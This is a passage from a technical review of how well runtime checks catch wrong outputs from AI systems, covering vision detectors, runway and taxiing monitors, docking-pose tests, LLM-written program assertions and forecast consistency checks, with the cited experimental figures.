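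| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes do not overlap heavily | Street video, driving scenes | 100% |
| Agree | Camera and lidar boxes match | Driving scenes | 98% |
| ECG | A heart rhythm does not switch and switch back within 30 seconds | Heart recordings | 100% |
| News | A face keeps its identity, gender and hair colour within a scene | 50 hours of television news | 100% |

With only 50 cases per rule, a score of 100 per cent is compatible with a true share as low as about 94 per cent, and a score of 88 per cent with a true share from about 76 to 94 per cent. The remaining flicker and appear alarms came from the monitor's mistakes in linking boxes between frames, not from errors by the detector.

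The rules also caught errors the detector had made with high confidence. For each of the three video rules, Kang and colleagues took the ten flagged errors with the highest confidence and ranked them against all the boxes the detector had drawn. Some reached the 94th percentile, so a confidence threshold high enough to reject them would have rejected about 94 per cent of all boxes. These percentiles don't show what probability the detector had assigned. The flicker figures are also indirect. A missing box has no confidence, so the experiment used the average confidence of the boxes in the surrounding frames. Because only the top ten errors per rule were ranked, the results show that the rules can catch confident errors but not what share of them they catch.

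The experiment examined only flagged frames, so it measured the share of alarms that were real but not detection power or the false alarm rate. Measuring detection power would have required searching the unflagged frames for errors, and the false alarm rate would have required a count of all correct outputs.

A high share of real alarms is also easier to reach when the detector is poor. The street-video detector was trained on still photographs and scored 34.4 out of 100 on mean average precision, a standard measure that is lowered by both missed and false detections. The camera detector for the driving scenes scored 10.6. If 96 per cent of a rule's alarms are real when one output in three is wrong, only about a third will be real when 1 per cent of outputs are wrong, even if the rule still flags the same shares of wrong and correct outputs.

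The choice of rules also favoured good results. Kang and colleagues had noticed the flickering while building a video system, contacts at a self-driving company had told them about the camera and lidar disagreements, and medical researchers had mentioned that the heart-rhythm network switched back and forth. The television researchers supplied segments they already knew were problematic. The scores therefore show that short rules can find faults people have already seen, but they provide little evidence about faults nobody has noticed. Testing for those would require choosing the rules before anyone looked at the model's mistakes.

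The flagged errors were at least common enough to affect the video detector's performance. Kang and colleagues retrained it on 1,000 frames, 750 of which had triggered the flicker rule, using corrections inferred from neighbouring frames instead of human labels. Its score rose from 34.4 to 49.9.

A later system, Fixy, needs fewer hand-written rules because it learns from data which values are usual, for instance that a vehicle is likely to travel at 30 mph but not at 300. It then ranks outputs by how unusual they are. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues) reports that this ranking was up to twice as precise as the earlier assertions. Fixy also found labelling errors in 70 per cent of the scenes in a popular driving dataset. Such errors complicate experiments on monitors in general, because a wrong label can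 make a correct alarm look false and a missed error look like a correct output.

### Pedestrians and other road users

Automotive researchers usually call such checks plausibility verification. *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception* (Keser, 2023) defines plausibility as the degree to which a network's outputs agree with established knowledge or expected behaviour. The paper is a plan for doctoral research and contains no measurements, but it identifies a limit that applies to many output checks. A verifier that is triggered when the network reports an object can find only ghosts, which are reported objects that do not exist. It cannot catch a missed pedestrian, usually the more dangerous mistake for a moving car, because there is no reported object to check.

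A monitor can get around this by looking for traces of the missing object elsewhere. The monitor in *Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (2023) compares detected people with detected body parts. A person without parts may be a false detection, and parts without a person suggest that the detector has missed someone. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021), a survey, describes a method by Ramanagopal and colleagues that finds missed objects by comparing the two images from a stereo camera and by comparing successive frames. Both methods rely on inconsistencies, so they can't detect a pedestrian in dark clothing if the system misses the person in every frame, in both images and in every body part.

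Checks that compare outputs over time can also raise the alarm too late. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, warn that a car keeps moving between a perception error and the alarm. The flicker rule can flag a lost pedestrian only when the box returns. If the system processes ten frames a second and loses the pedestrian for five of them, the alarm comes about half a second late, after a car at 50 km/h has travelled about seven metres. Kang and colleagues had not thoroughly tested their assertions in real-time systems, and they suggested running them on recorded data where delays matter. Used that way, the rules can help with finding faults and retraining, but they are a much weaker safeguard than a monitor that can stop the car.

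Some checks compare different outputs computed from the same image. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) describes one by Klingner and colleagues for a network that estimates each pixel's distance and the type of object it belongs to. The edge of a car should appear in the same place in the image, the distance map and the object map. Klingner and colleagues used mismatched edges to detect adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an image slightly to make the network fail. An attack that disturbs one map more than the other tends to misalign the edges. The check can miss ordinary mistakes, such as labelling a van as a lorry, because they can leave the edges aligned.

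### Human poses

Networks that estimate human poses take a photograph and output the three-dimensional positions of the joints, which can be checked against human anatomy. *RepNet* (2019) relies on a person's left and right limbs being about equally long. It measures the upper and lower arms and legs in the estimated pose and adds up the differences between the two sides. If one forearm is 25 cm long, the other is 29 cm and the other limb pairs match, the symmetry error is 4 cm.

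Researchers normally score these networks by the average distance between the estimated joints and the true ones. *RepNet* points out that a pose can score well and still break the body's symmetry or bend a joint too far. A symmetrical pose can also be wrong. In a single photograph, a forearm pointing towards the camera can look almost the same as one pointing away from it. A network that picks the wrong direction gets the pose badly wrong, but both forearms keep their length, so the symmetry error stays at zero. *RepNet* used the symmetry error to compare networks, so its results show how plausible their poses are, not how many wrong poses an alarm would catch.

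Another monitor, ATOM, checks the pose against the photograph. According to *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, Gupta and colleagues built it for GraphCMR, a network that outputs a mesh of the whole body. ATOM scores the mesh's correctness by how well it lines up with the person in the image, so it can catch a perfectly symmetrical body in the wrong place, which a check on limb lengths would miss. The forearm pointing the wrong way is harder to catch because its outline may still fit. ATOM is also a trained network, so it has the usual weaknesses of learned monitors.

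### Runways

Runway monitors come closer to fault detection theory because the exact shape and size of a runway are known. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network to find the four corners of a runway in an image taken during approach. A computer can use the corners to work out where the aircraft is and to run a check adapted from one that satellite navigation receivers use to spot a faulty satellite signal.

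The four runway corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation make up six unknowns, which leaves two spare equations. The monitor finds the position and orientation that best explain the reported corners, then calculates where the corners of the real runway would appear from there. It divides the difference between each reported and calculated coordinate by the error that the network predicts for that coordinate, and adds the squares of the results. With two spare equations, a threshold of about 5.99 for this sum gives a 5 per cent false alarm rate, as in Gustafsson's example with two residuals.

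The check divides by the network's predicted error, so it is not fully independent of the network's confidence. This is an advantage for confident errors, because a misplaced corner produces a larger residual when the network is more certain of it. A corner that is five pixels out of place counts as five standard deviations if the network predicted an error of one pixel, but as only one if it predicted five.

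Overconfidence also causes false alarms. Valentin and colleagues found their predictions well calibrated, but suggested raising the predicted errors by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use. If the true errors were 20 per cent larger than predicted, the false alarm rate at a threshold of 5.99 would be about 12 per cent instead of 5 per cent. On the 1,261 validation images, however, the residuals followed the theoretical distribution closely.

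To test the alarm, Valentin and colleagues simulated a failure in which the network places the far end of the runway much too close. They shifted the far end by 184 metres in every validation image and recalculated the residuals, which were clearly separated from those of the unaltered predictions. The paper does not report detection power or a false alarm rate at a particular threshold, but the clear separation implies that a suitable threshold would catch nearly all these errors with few false alarms.

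However, the experimenters chose an error that is easy to detect, because it is large and moves two corners while leaving the other two in place. Detection power depends on the size of an error, so the result is little evidence of how well the check would detect a shift of 20 metres. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that detection gets worse as the errors in the corners become more correlated, and becomes impossible when they are perfectly correlated. Perfectly correlated errors could arise at an airport with two identical parallel runways. If the network marked the corners of the wrong runway, they would fit together perfectly but put the aircraft to one side of its true position. The experiment could not have revealed much about this kind of mistake, because its images were already cropped to contain the right runway.

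Other monitors deal with aircraft on the ground. He, Schumann and Yu (2022), in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, worked with a network that steers an aircraft along the centre line while it taxis. From camera images, the network estimates how far the aircraft is from the line and how many degrees its heading is off. The rules combine limits with durations:

- The speed must stay between 0 and 5 m/s.
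- The estimated heading error must stay within 10 degrees, except for lapses shorter than about two seconds.
- No more than three such lapses may occur in 20 seconds.
- The aircraft should be near the end of the runway after four to five minutes.

If an important rule fails, a switch transfers control to a simpler backup or stops the aircraft. He and colleagues ran the system in a flight simulator but did not publish the detection power or false alarm rate of these rules.

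A limit on the estimated heading cannot distinguish a wrong estimate from a real deviation. If the aircraft has turned 12 degrees off course, an estimate of 12 degrees is correct but breaks the limit, while an estimate of 2 degrees is wrong but passes. Stopping may still be sensible in the first case, but it counts as a false alarm if the goal is to catch wrong outputs. The limit is also wide compared with ordinary errors. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports an average heading error of 7.86 for TaxiNet, a similar network, so a typical error on a well-aligned aircraft would stay within 10 degrees. The rule about reaching the end of the runway can catch some of the errors the limit misses, because it depends on where the aircraft has gone, not on the estimated heading.

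The simulator runs also showed that lighting caused failures, which nobody would have found from the outputs alone. The system did well only between about 9 am and 1 pm. Early in the morning the images were darker than those in the training data, and in the afternoon the aircraft's own shadow fell across the view. He and colleagues used this sort of analysis to design further monitors that inspect the camera image, for example for dirt on the lens in places where it would affect the steering.

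### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Much of the research on monitors tries to detect unfamiliar inputs, such as a dark image or an unexpected shadow, instead of wrong outputs. Of the 16 methods in the survey by Schotschneider and colleagues, ten are meant to catch inputs that differ from the training data or belong to new classes. Such methods are useful because a network can assign a high probability to a wrong answer when an input is unlike its training data. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits and then showed it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It classified about 4,000 of them as a digit with a probability of at least 0.95. A structural check on the output wouldn't catch these errors, since each answer is a valid digit, but a detector of unfamiliar inputs could flag a picture of a shirt because it doesn't look like a digit.

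A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs well may still detect errors poorly. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured this difference by simulating a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. They could do this because they knew which images came from the familiar test set and which they had added. The added images included pictures of new kinds of object, pictures with altered brightness or sharpness, and adversarial attacks. They tested 27 combinations of familiar and added images, each with two image classifiers.

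The classifier misidentified every added image that showed a new kind of object, so these experiments should have been the detector's best case. The detector still missed more than 7 per cent of the classifier's errors in most of them, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more with altered images and attacks. It also rejected many correct answers, because the classifiers could still recognise many of the altered images.

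Even the 7 per cent figure probably overstates the detector's performance, because it depends on how many unfamiliar images the experimenter adds. Suppose a classifier gets 500 of 10,000 familiar images wrong. If the test adds 10,000 pictures of new objects, a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs catches 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95 per cent. If the test adds only 100, the same detector catches 100 of 600 errors, or 17 per cent. A system that mostly processes familiar scenes would be closer to the second case.

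Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors across the 54 scenarios. The ranking depended on whether the monitors were judged on catching errors or on recognising unfamiliar images. Outside-the-Box, which flags an image when the network's internal values leave the range they had during training, clearly caught the largest share of errors but had no clear lead at recognising unfamiliar images. A simple version of it caught 75 per cent of the errors on average, and 68 per cent of its alarms were correct. Leaving out the training images that the classifier got wrong raised the share of errors caught to 77 per cent and didn't change the share of correct alarms.

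None of the six was a structural check, so the experiment doesn't show how the flicker rule or the runway residual would have ranked. It does show that a comparison should test every monitor on the same outputs from the same model, and score it on detecting wrong outputs, not strange inputs. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, by Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, proposes suitable measures for a classifier that withholds suspect answers. One is detection power, the fraction of its errors that the classifier withholds. Another is the share of withheld answers that were wrong, which Kang and colleagues measured. A monitor can do very well on the second measure by withholding only a few blatant errors, so that measure alone doesn't show whether the monitor catches most errors or hardly any.

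*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to runway detection. The first monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and orientation are within the range for which the system was designed. The second looks for unusual brightness, colour or detail in the image, and the third examines the network's internal values after it has processed the image. The test set has 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that do not appear in the training data, plus 15 degraded versions of each image, with effects such as fog, blur and noise, which add another 33,180. The whole image counts as an error if the network misses the runway, reports a false one or draws a box that fits too loosely. The paper evaluates every monitor by the same three quantities: the dangerous images it filters out, the dangerous ones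 it lets through and the safe ones it wrongly rejects.

This design is fairer than testing one planted mistake, because the network makes its own errors. The experimenters still choose the fog and blur, so the mix of errors may not match what an aircraft would meet. The paper also classes consistency checks, such as rules about the position and shape of a box, as a way to find model errors, but its experiment uses the network's internal values instead. It describes these checks as highly specific to their application and dependent on expert knowledge, which may be one reason comparisons tend to leave them out. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, advise testing a monitor against every threat that a safety analysis identifies, since it may handle one well and another badly. For structural checks, this would mean reporting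 separate rates for ghosts, missed objects and wrong positions.

Even a complete count of wrong outputs may not measure danger. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) compared the size of a network's errors with whether the vehicle it controlled actually failed. The two did not match well, and changing the error threshold did not fix this. The study also tested an ensemble, a group of networks that raises an alarm when its members disagree. In some situations the members were confidently wrong together, so the ensemble raised no alarm.

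## Experiments on AI predictions in science, code and text

Developers of vision systems can usually describe a correct output only roughly. Some other outputs must obey an exact rule, and mathematicians can prove how many errors a check of that rule will catch. One example is a test for matrix multiplication, which provides a standard for judging the weaker checks that researchers have tried on molecules, programs and forecasts.

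### A check with proven detection power

Suppose a program reports that the product of two n × n matrices, A and B, is C. Computing the product again by the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Mārtiņš Freivalds devised a cheaper test. The checker tosses a coin for each entry of a column r, writes 0 or 1 accordingly, and calculates the residual

A(Br) − Cr

This takes only about 3n² multiplications, and the result is always zero when C is correct.

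For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program reports 51 instead of 50. Two coin tosses can produce four different columns:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Flagged |
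| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Flagged |

The wrong answer survives one round half the time, which is the highest rate possible for any wrong answer. If an entry in C is wrong and all the other coin tosses have been made, the two possible results of the toss for its column give different residuals, so at most one of them can be zero. Each new round halves the chance of survival again, to below one in a million after 20 rounds. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for repeating the calculation.

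A fixed r would always miss some errors, as any fixed parity check does. For example, the column (1, 0) misses every error in the second column of C. Freivalds' test avoids this by choosing r at random after the program has reported its answer. With exact arithmetic, the test never flags a correct product, but rounding errors would make a threshold necessary. Passing many rounds is close to proof that the multiplication is right, but it doesn't show that A and B were the right matrices to multiply.

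### Molecules with the right shape in the wrong place

Many drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein. Docking programs predict how such a molecule, called a ligand, sits in the protein. The predicted arrangement is called a pose. Researchers usually count a pose as correct if its atoms are, on a root-mean-square average, within 2 ångströms (Å) of their positions in an experimental structure. For comparison, a bond between two carbon atoms is typically about 1.5 Å long.

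Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, pointed out that a pose can meet this standard and still be physically impossible. They built a set of tests that includes the following:

- **Bond lengths:** No bond may be shorter than 75 per cent of the lower limit for its type, or longer than 125 per cent of the upper limit.
- **Overlapping atoms:** The distance between a ligand atom and a protein atom must be more than 0.75 times the sum of their radii. For two carbon atoms, this means more than about 2.55 Å.
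- **Handedness:** Some molecules have two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. The pose must keep the form that the user specified.

Other tests check bond angles, the flatness of rings and the energy of the ligand's shape. Buttenschoen and colleagues set the thresholds so that nearly all experimental structures would pass. The energy test, for example, rejects only one structure in each of their two test sets. False alarms are rare partly because they dropped every structure with a reported atomic clash while assembling the larger set, which removed about a quarter of the candidates left at that stage.

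They then tested five deep learning programs and two conventional ones. The table shows results for five of the seven on an older test set of 85 complexes, most of which were in the deep learning programs' training data.

| Program | Poses within 2 Å | Within 2 Å and passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| DiffDock (deep learning) | 72% | 47% |
| TankBind (deep learning) | 59% | 5.9% |
| Uni-Mol (deep learning) | 45% | 12% |
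| Gold (conventional) | 67% | 64% |
| AutoDock Vina (conventional) | 58% | 56% |

The tests rejected about a third of DiffDock's well-placed poses and nine in ten of TankBind's. On 308 newer complexes, which none of the deep learning programs had trained on, 12 per cent of DiffDock's poses were both well placed and valid, compared with 55 per cent of Gold's.

All the rejected poses in the table were in roughly the right place, so their errors were in the ligand's shape. A standard physics calculation that relaxes the ligand into a lower-energy shape repaired many such poses. The table doesn't show how many misplaced poses the tests would flag, which matters more to someone who wants to know where a drug binds.

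Newer models produce far fewer invalid poses. *Pearl* (2025) describes a model that produced at least one accurate and valid pose in five attempts for 84.7 per cent of the newer complexes. Requiring validity lowered its success rate by only 0.4 per cent, so in nearly all its failures, no pose was close enough to the true one. *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (2026) reports pass rates of 89 to 92 per cent for its own model and a competitor, Boltz-1x. Some of the rejected poses were accurate. In these, the ligand was correctly bound to an ion, and the tests wrongly flagged the close contact as a clash.

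*Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on misplaced poses. The researchers studied seven models that predict the protein and the ligand together, with 25 poses for each case. They discarded the poses that failed PoseBusters and picked the remaining pose with the highest ipTM, the model's confidence in how the protein and ligand fit together. Although every pick had passed all the PoseBusters tests, 7.9 per cent were wrong in the tenth of cases with the highest ipTM, and 72.7 per cent were wrong in the tenth with the lowest.

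Failing the tests is also weak evidence that a pose is in the wrong place. The tests rejected all 25 poses in 6.2 per cent of all cases, and in 5.5 per cent of the cases where all 25 were correctly placed. Broster and colleagues' averages imply that about 45 per cent of cases had all 25 in the right place, so the rejection rate in the remaining cases must have been roughly 7 per cent. Flagging cases this way is therefore only slightly better than flagging them at random, though the comparison is rough because it counts only cases in which every pose failed.

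Agreement among the 25 poses was more informative. Broster and colleagues scored each case by how closely every pose matched its three nearest neighbours. In the tenth of cases with the most agreement, 3.9 per cent of the picks were wrong, compared with 94.2 per cent in the tenth with the least. The score only compares the model's poses with each other, so it can't detect an error when the model produces the same wrong pose every time.

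### Confident errors in protein structures

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, gives each amino acid residue in a protein a confidence score from 0 to 100. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared its predictions with structures determined by X-ray crystallography. Among residues with scores above 90, which AlphaFold's users treat as very high, the median error was 0.6 Å, but 10 per cent were more than 2 Å out of place. That share was 22 per cent for scores between 80 and 90, and 33 per cent for scores between 70 and 80.

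Some of these differences may not be errors, because proteins are flexible and two crystal structures of the same protein differ by a median of 0.3 Å. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore also compared the side chains, the groups of atoms that branch off a protein's backbone, directly with the experimental data. Of the side chains predicted with at least moderate confidence, 20 per cent differed substantially from the published structure and 7 per cent were clearly incompatible with the data. For pairs of crystal structures, the figures were 6 and 2 per cent.

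Tests of bond lengths and clashes are poorly suited to catching such errors. A side chain can rotate, and larger parts of a protein can shift, without changing any bond length. The tests also cover only short distances, where AlphaFold's predictions are most accurate. For atoms 4 to 8 Å apart, its distances typically differed from the published ones by only 0.1 Å, about as much as two crystal structures differ from each other. For atoms around 50 Å apart, the typical difference was 0.7 Å, compared with 0.4 Å between crystal structures. Comparison with X-ray data, a second-source check, revealed the errors.

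### Assertions about programs

A postcondition is an assertion that must hold whenever a function finishes successfully. Programmers can use postconditions to state what a correct result should look like, but good ones are hard to write. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) had language models write postconditions from the comments that describe each function.

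In one example, a programmer wants a function to remove every number that occurs more than once, so [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should become [1, 3, 4]. The comment describing the function doesn't make clear whether one copy of the 2 should stay. One assertion GPT-4 wrote required the input and output to contain the same number of distinct values. This rejects the correct answer, because the input has four distinct values and the output has three. Another assertion correctly required every number in the output to occur exactly once in the input, but it would also accept an empty list.

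Endres and colleagues first used 164 short Python problems. To collect wrong programs, they had GPT-3.5 attempt each problem many times and kept the attempts that failed the tests. They also told it to write programs with deliberate mistakes. The next table shows how many of these wrong programs a correct GPT-4 assertion caught on average, for five of the nine assertion types they identified.

| Type of assertion | Example | Unintended mistakes caught | All mistakes caught |
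|---|---|---|---|
| Type | The result is a whole number | 14% | 27% |
| Bounds | The result is at least zero | 23% | 34% |
| Size or content of a list | The result is longer than the input | 45% | 57% |
| Condition | If the text has no "A", the result is false | 58% | 64% |
| Equality | The first element is twice the input | 82% | 89% |

Type checks were the weakest of the five kinds of check and the most common, appearing in 47 per cent of the assertions. All five kinds caught a smaller share of the unintended mistakes than of the full set of mistakes, which supports the suspicion that planted errors are easier to find than natural ones.

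Stronger assertions were also more often wrong. When Endres and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe the function's full behaviour, 63 per cent of its assertions were correct, meaning that they accepted the correct program on every test. The correct ones caught 81 per cent of the unintended mistakes on average. When they asked it to describe only one aspect, 77 per cent were correct, but the correct ones caught only 40 per cent of the mistakes.

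Results on real software were much worse. The second experiment used 525 historical bugs from Java projects, with ten assertions for each of the 840 functions that programmers had changed to fix them. A bug counted as caught if at least one assertion passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one. GPT-4 caught 47 bugs (9 per cent) when given the buggy code and 35 (7 per cent) when given only the comments. Two models and both kinds of prompt together caught 64 bugs (12 per cent).

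Of the 8,400 assertions GPT-4 wrote with the code in view, 27 per cent did not compile, and 34 per cent (about 2,900) ran but rejected correct behaviour, so they would have raised false alarms. The other 39 per cent were correct, but most of these caught nothing. The whole set caught 47 bugs. Endres and colleagues could pick out the useful assertions because they had the fixed programs, but someone looking for an unknown bug would have to investigate the false alarms as well. *SpecProbe* (2025) uses the same collection of bugs and also counts a bug as caught if any one of the generated postconditions detects it, so its measure favours the method in the same way.

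The figure is low partly because these postconditions apply only when a function returns a result. Some bugs make a program stop with an error message, or carry on when it should have stopped. TOGA, a tool that uses a neural network to predict how a test should end, found 42 of the bugs. Most of the 42 involved such error messages, and only five were among the 64 that the postconditions caught.

Learning the expectations from the program itself worked badly. Rules learned from a buggy program tend to include the bug as normal behavior. Daikon, an older tool, records relationships that always hold while a program runs. Endres and colleagues ran it on the buggy code for the 101 bugs that the other two methods had found between them. It produced postconditions for 78 of the bugs, but only three of its postconditions separated the buggy version from the fixed one, and two of those three would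 have rejected correct results on other inputs.

Language models can make the same mistake. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that tests written by these models tend to record what the code does instead of what it should do. It cites a study in which writing tests from faulty code lowered the share of faults caught from 25 to about 14 per cent. This seems to conflict with GPT-4's better results when it could see the buggy Java code. The comments in those projects probably left out information that the model needed and could get from the code, even though the code was faulty.

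In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma, 2026), models wrote a program's expected results from its written requirements alone. Their answers matched the requirements more closely than they matched the program, as an independent check should, but their quality varied widely across bugs and models.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

Nobody can check a forecast's accuracy until the outcome is known, but forecasts of related events must be consistent with each other. The probabilities that an event will and will not happen must add up to 1, and a candidate can't be more likely to win by at least five points than by at least one. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues built ten checks based on rules like these in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They followed work by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), who had found that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 broke even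 the rule about an event and its negation.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 that a candidate will be elected and 0.7 that someone else will. These add up to 1.2 instead of 1, so at least one is wrong. Paleka and colleagues measure the size of a violation by how much a gambler could be sure of winning from it. If a gambler sold the model a bet on each outcome, using its probabilities as prices in dollars, and the winning bet paid $1, the gambler would collect $1.20, pay out $1, and keep 20 cents whoever is elected.

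Their actual measure assumes a market in which prices move as people trade. For an event with probability p and a negation with probability q, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For the pair 0.5 and 0.7, V is about 0.043. The alarm threshold is 0.01, which corresponds to the pair 0.5 and 0.6. The measure is stricter when probabilities are extreme. For example, the pair 0.89 and 0.01 has a total that differs from 1 by 0.1, as does the pair 0.5 and 0.6, but its V is about 0.057. This helps detect errors in confident forecasts, but only if the forecasts are inconsistent.

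A confident error can also be consistent. If a model gives 0.95 to an event whose true probability is 0.2, and 0.05 to its negation, the probabilities sum to 1 and V is zero. The two errors, +0.75 and −0.75, cancel, as equal errors before and after the pipe junction did. A forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything also passes this check.

Violations were nonetheless common in 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, exceeded the threshold on 52 to 58 per cent of pairs consisting of an event and its negation. Across all ten checks, its share of violations ranged from 18 to 66 per cent, depending on the check and the source of the questions.

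Paleka and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent forecasters were less accurate. Across the systems they tested, the correlation between overall inconsistency and the Brier score, for which lower is better, ranged from 0.49 to 0.85. On questions from forecasting websites, the correlation reached 0.92 for a check on conditional probabilities and 0.60 to 0.67 for the negation check. On questions generated from news articles, the correlation for the negation check was negative. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which may account for part of the relationship.

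These correlations compare whole systems, so they don't show whether a model's inconsistent answers are more likely to be wrong than its consistent ones, which is what matters for a monitor. Paleka and colleagues found that adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks did not reliably improve their accuracy.

Newer models still give inconsistent probabilities. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, on 14 related questions about a stock's next-day return. In one case, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to the return falling in one range, 0.3833 to the adjacent range and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The first two probabilities add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. A bettor could exploit this gap with three equal bets for a guaranteed profit of about 0.011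 per unit staked.

The worst of the forecasts must be wrong by at least the amount of this profit, because true probabilities are always consistent. In this case, at least one of the three forecasts was wrong by 0.011 or more. The average profit across all cases ranged from 0.002 for the most consistent model, GPT-OSS-120B, to 0.199 for the least consistent, Mistral Small 3.2. At least one forecast in a typical set was therefore off by about 20 percentage points or more for Mistral and 0.2 points or more for GPT-OSS-120B, although GPT-OSS-120B's true errors may be much larger.

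Ranking the 15 models by consistency gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. However, their accuracy hardly differed, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, and some models' training data may have included the outcomes.

The way Andrews and Sarkar asked the questions greatly affected how much inconsistency they found. GPT-OSS-120B became much more inconsistent when the user added a note saying that their gut feeling was about 70 per cent. Repeating a question revealed little, because 95 per cent of the model's answers were identical in all five attempts. The inconsistency almost vanished when the model received all 14 questions at once, perhaps because it reasoned more carefully or because it adjusted the numbers to fit together. A monitor that relies on contradictions therefore has to submit the questions separately.

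Training can also change consistency without making it a better guide to accuracy. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a small model to forecast reduced its consistency violations by 15 per cent overall but increased its violations of the negation rule by 46 per cent. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) found that larger models looked more consistent at least partly because they gave extreme answers regardless of the question, and the measure could not distinguish this from real coherence.

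Contradictions may be more useful as a reason to re-examine the answers. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a system answers related questions separately, then reconciles the answers by examining the reasoning behind each, whereas Paleka and colleagues had adjusted only the numbers. Reconciling them this way improved both consistency and accuracy.

### How detection power changes

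The four kinds of check differ in how much of the correct answer their expectations determine.

| Output | What the expectation determines | Errors caught | Correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix product | The whole answer | At least 50% per round, over 99.9999% after 20 rounds | None with exact arithmetic |
| Ligand pose | The shape but not the position | All 25 poses rejected in roughly 7% of cases with at least one wrong pose | All 25 rejected in 5.5% of cases with no wrong pose |
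| Program | From the type of the result to its exact value | 14% to 82% of unintended mistakes in short programs, 9% of real bugs | 34% of GPT-4's assertions for real code rejected correct behaviour |
| Forecast | How several answers must fit together | No measured rate for single answers | None if the true probabilities are reported exactly |

The rates come from different kinds of test, so only large differences between rows are meaningful. How many errors a check detects depends on how few wrong results satisfy it, as well as on how certain the expectation is. The rule that probabilities add up to 1 is as certain as the rules of matrix multiplication, but a forecaster can give an event any probability and still satisfy the rule by giving the remaining probability to its negation. The assertions about short programs show the same effect within a single experiment. A type check and an equality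 can both be certain to hold for every correct result, but the equality caught almost six times as many unintended mistakes because far fewer wrong results satisfy it.

A more specific expectation is harder to get right unless it comes from mathematics. For example, more than a third of GPT-4's full descriptions of short programs were wrong. In the extreme case, whoever writes the check has to solve the same problem as the system and may also get it wrong.

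Detection power can also decline as AI systems improve. The PoseBusters tests rejected nine in ten of TankBind's well-placed poses but hardly affected Pearl's success rate, because Pearl made few of the errors they detect. Pearl's remaining errors were mostly in position, which the tests barely cover. A detection rate measured on one model may therefore be far too high for its successor, even if the successor is more accurate overall.

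Freivalds' test doesn't lose power in this way, because the program has no access to the random vector r when it produces its answer. A monitor for forecasts could similarly choose related questions at random after the model has answered the first one, and ask them in separate sessions. This would make it harder for a model to pass by tailoring its answers to be consistent, but it would not detect a model whose answers all follow correctly from the same mistaken belief.

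## Checks that share the error, and checks that are themselves wrong

Common-cause failures and false alarms were problems long before AI, and research on shared errors began with human programmers.

### Programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Each version acts as a second-source check on the others. The method relies on the versions failing independently. If they do, two versions that each fail on one input in a thousand will both fail on only one in a million.

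*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar reflections, work out which of 15 conditions they met and decide whether to launch an interceptor. One condition was that a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given radius. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another.

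Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it could enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared their results with those of a reference program. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the reference.

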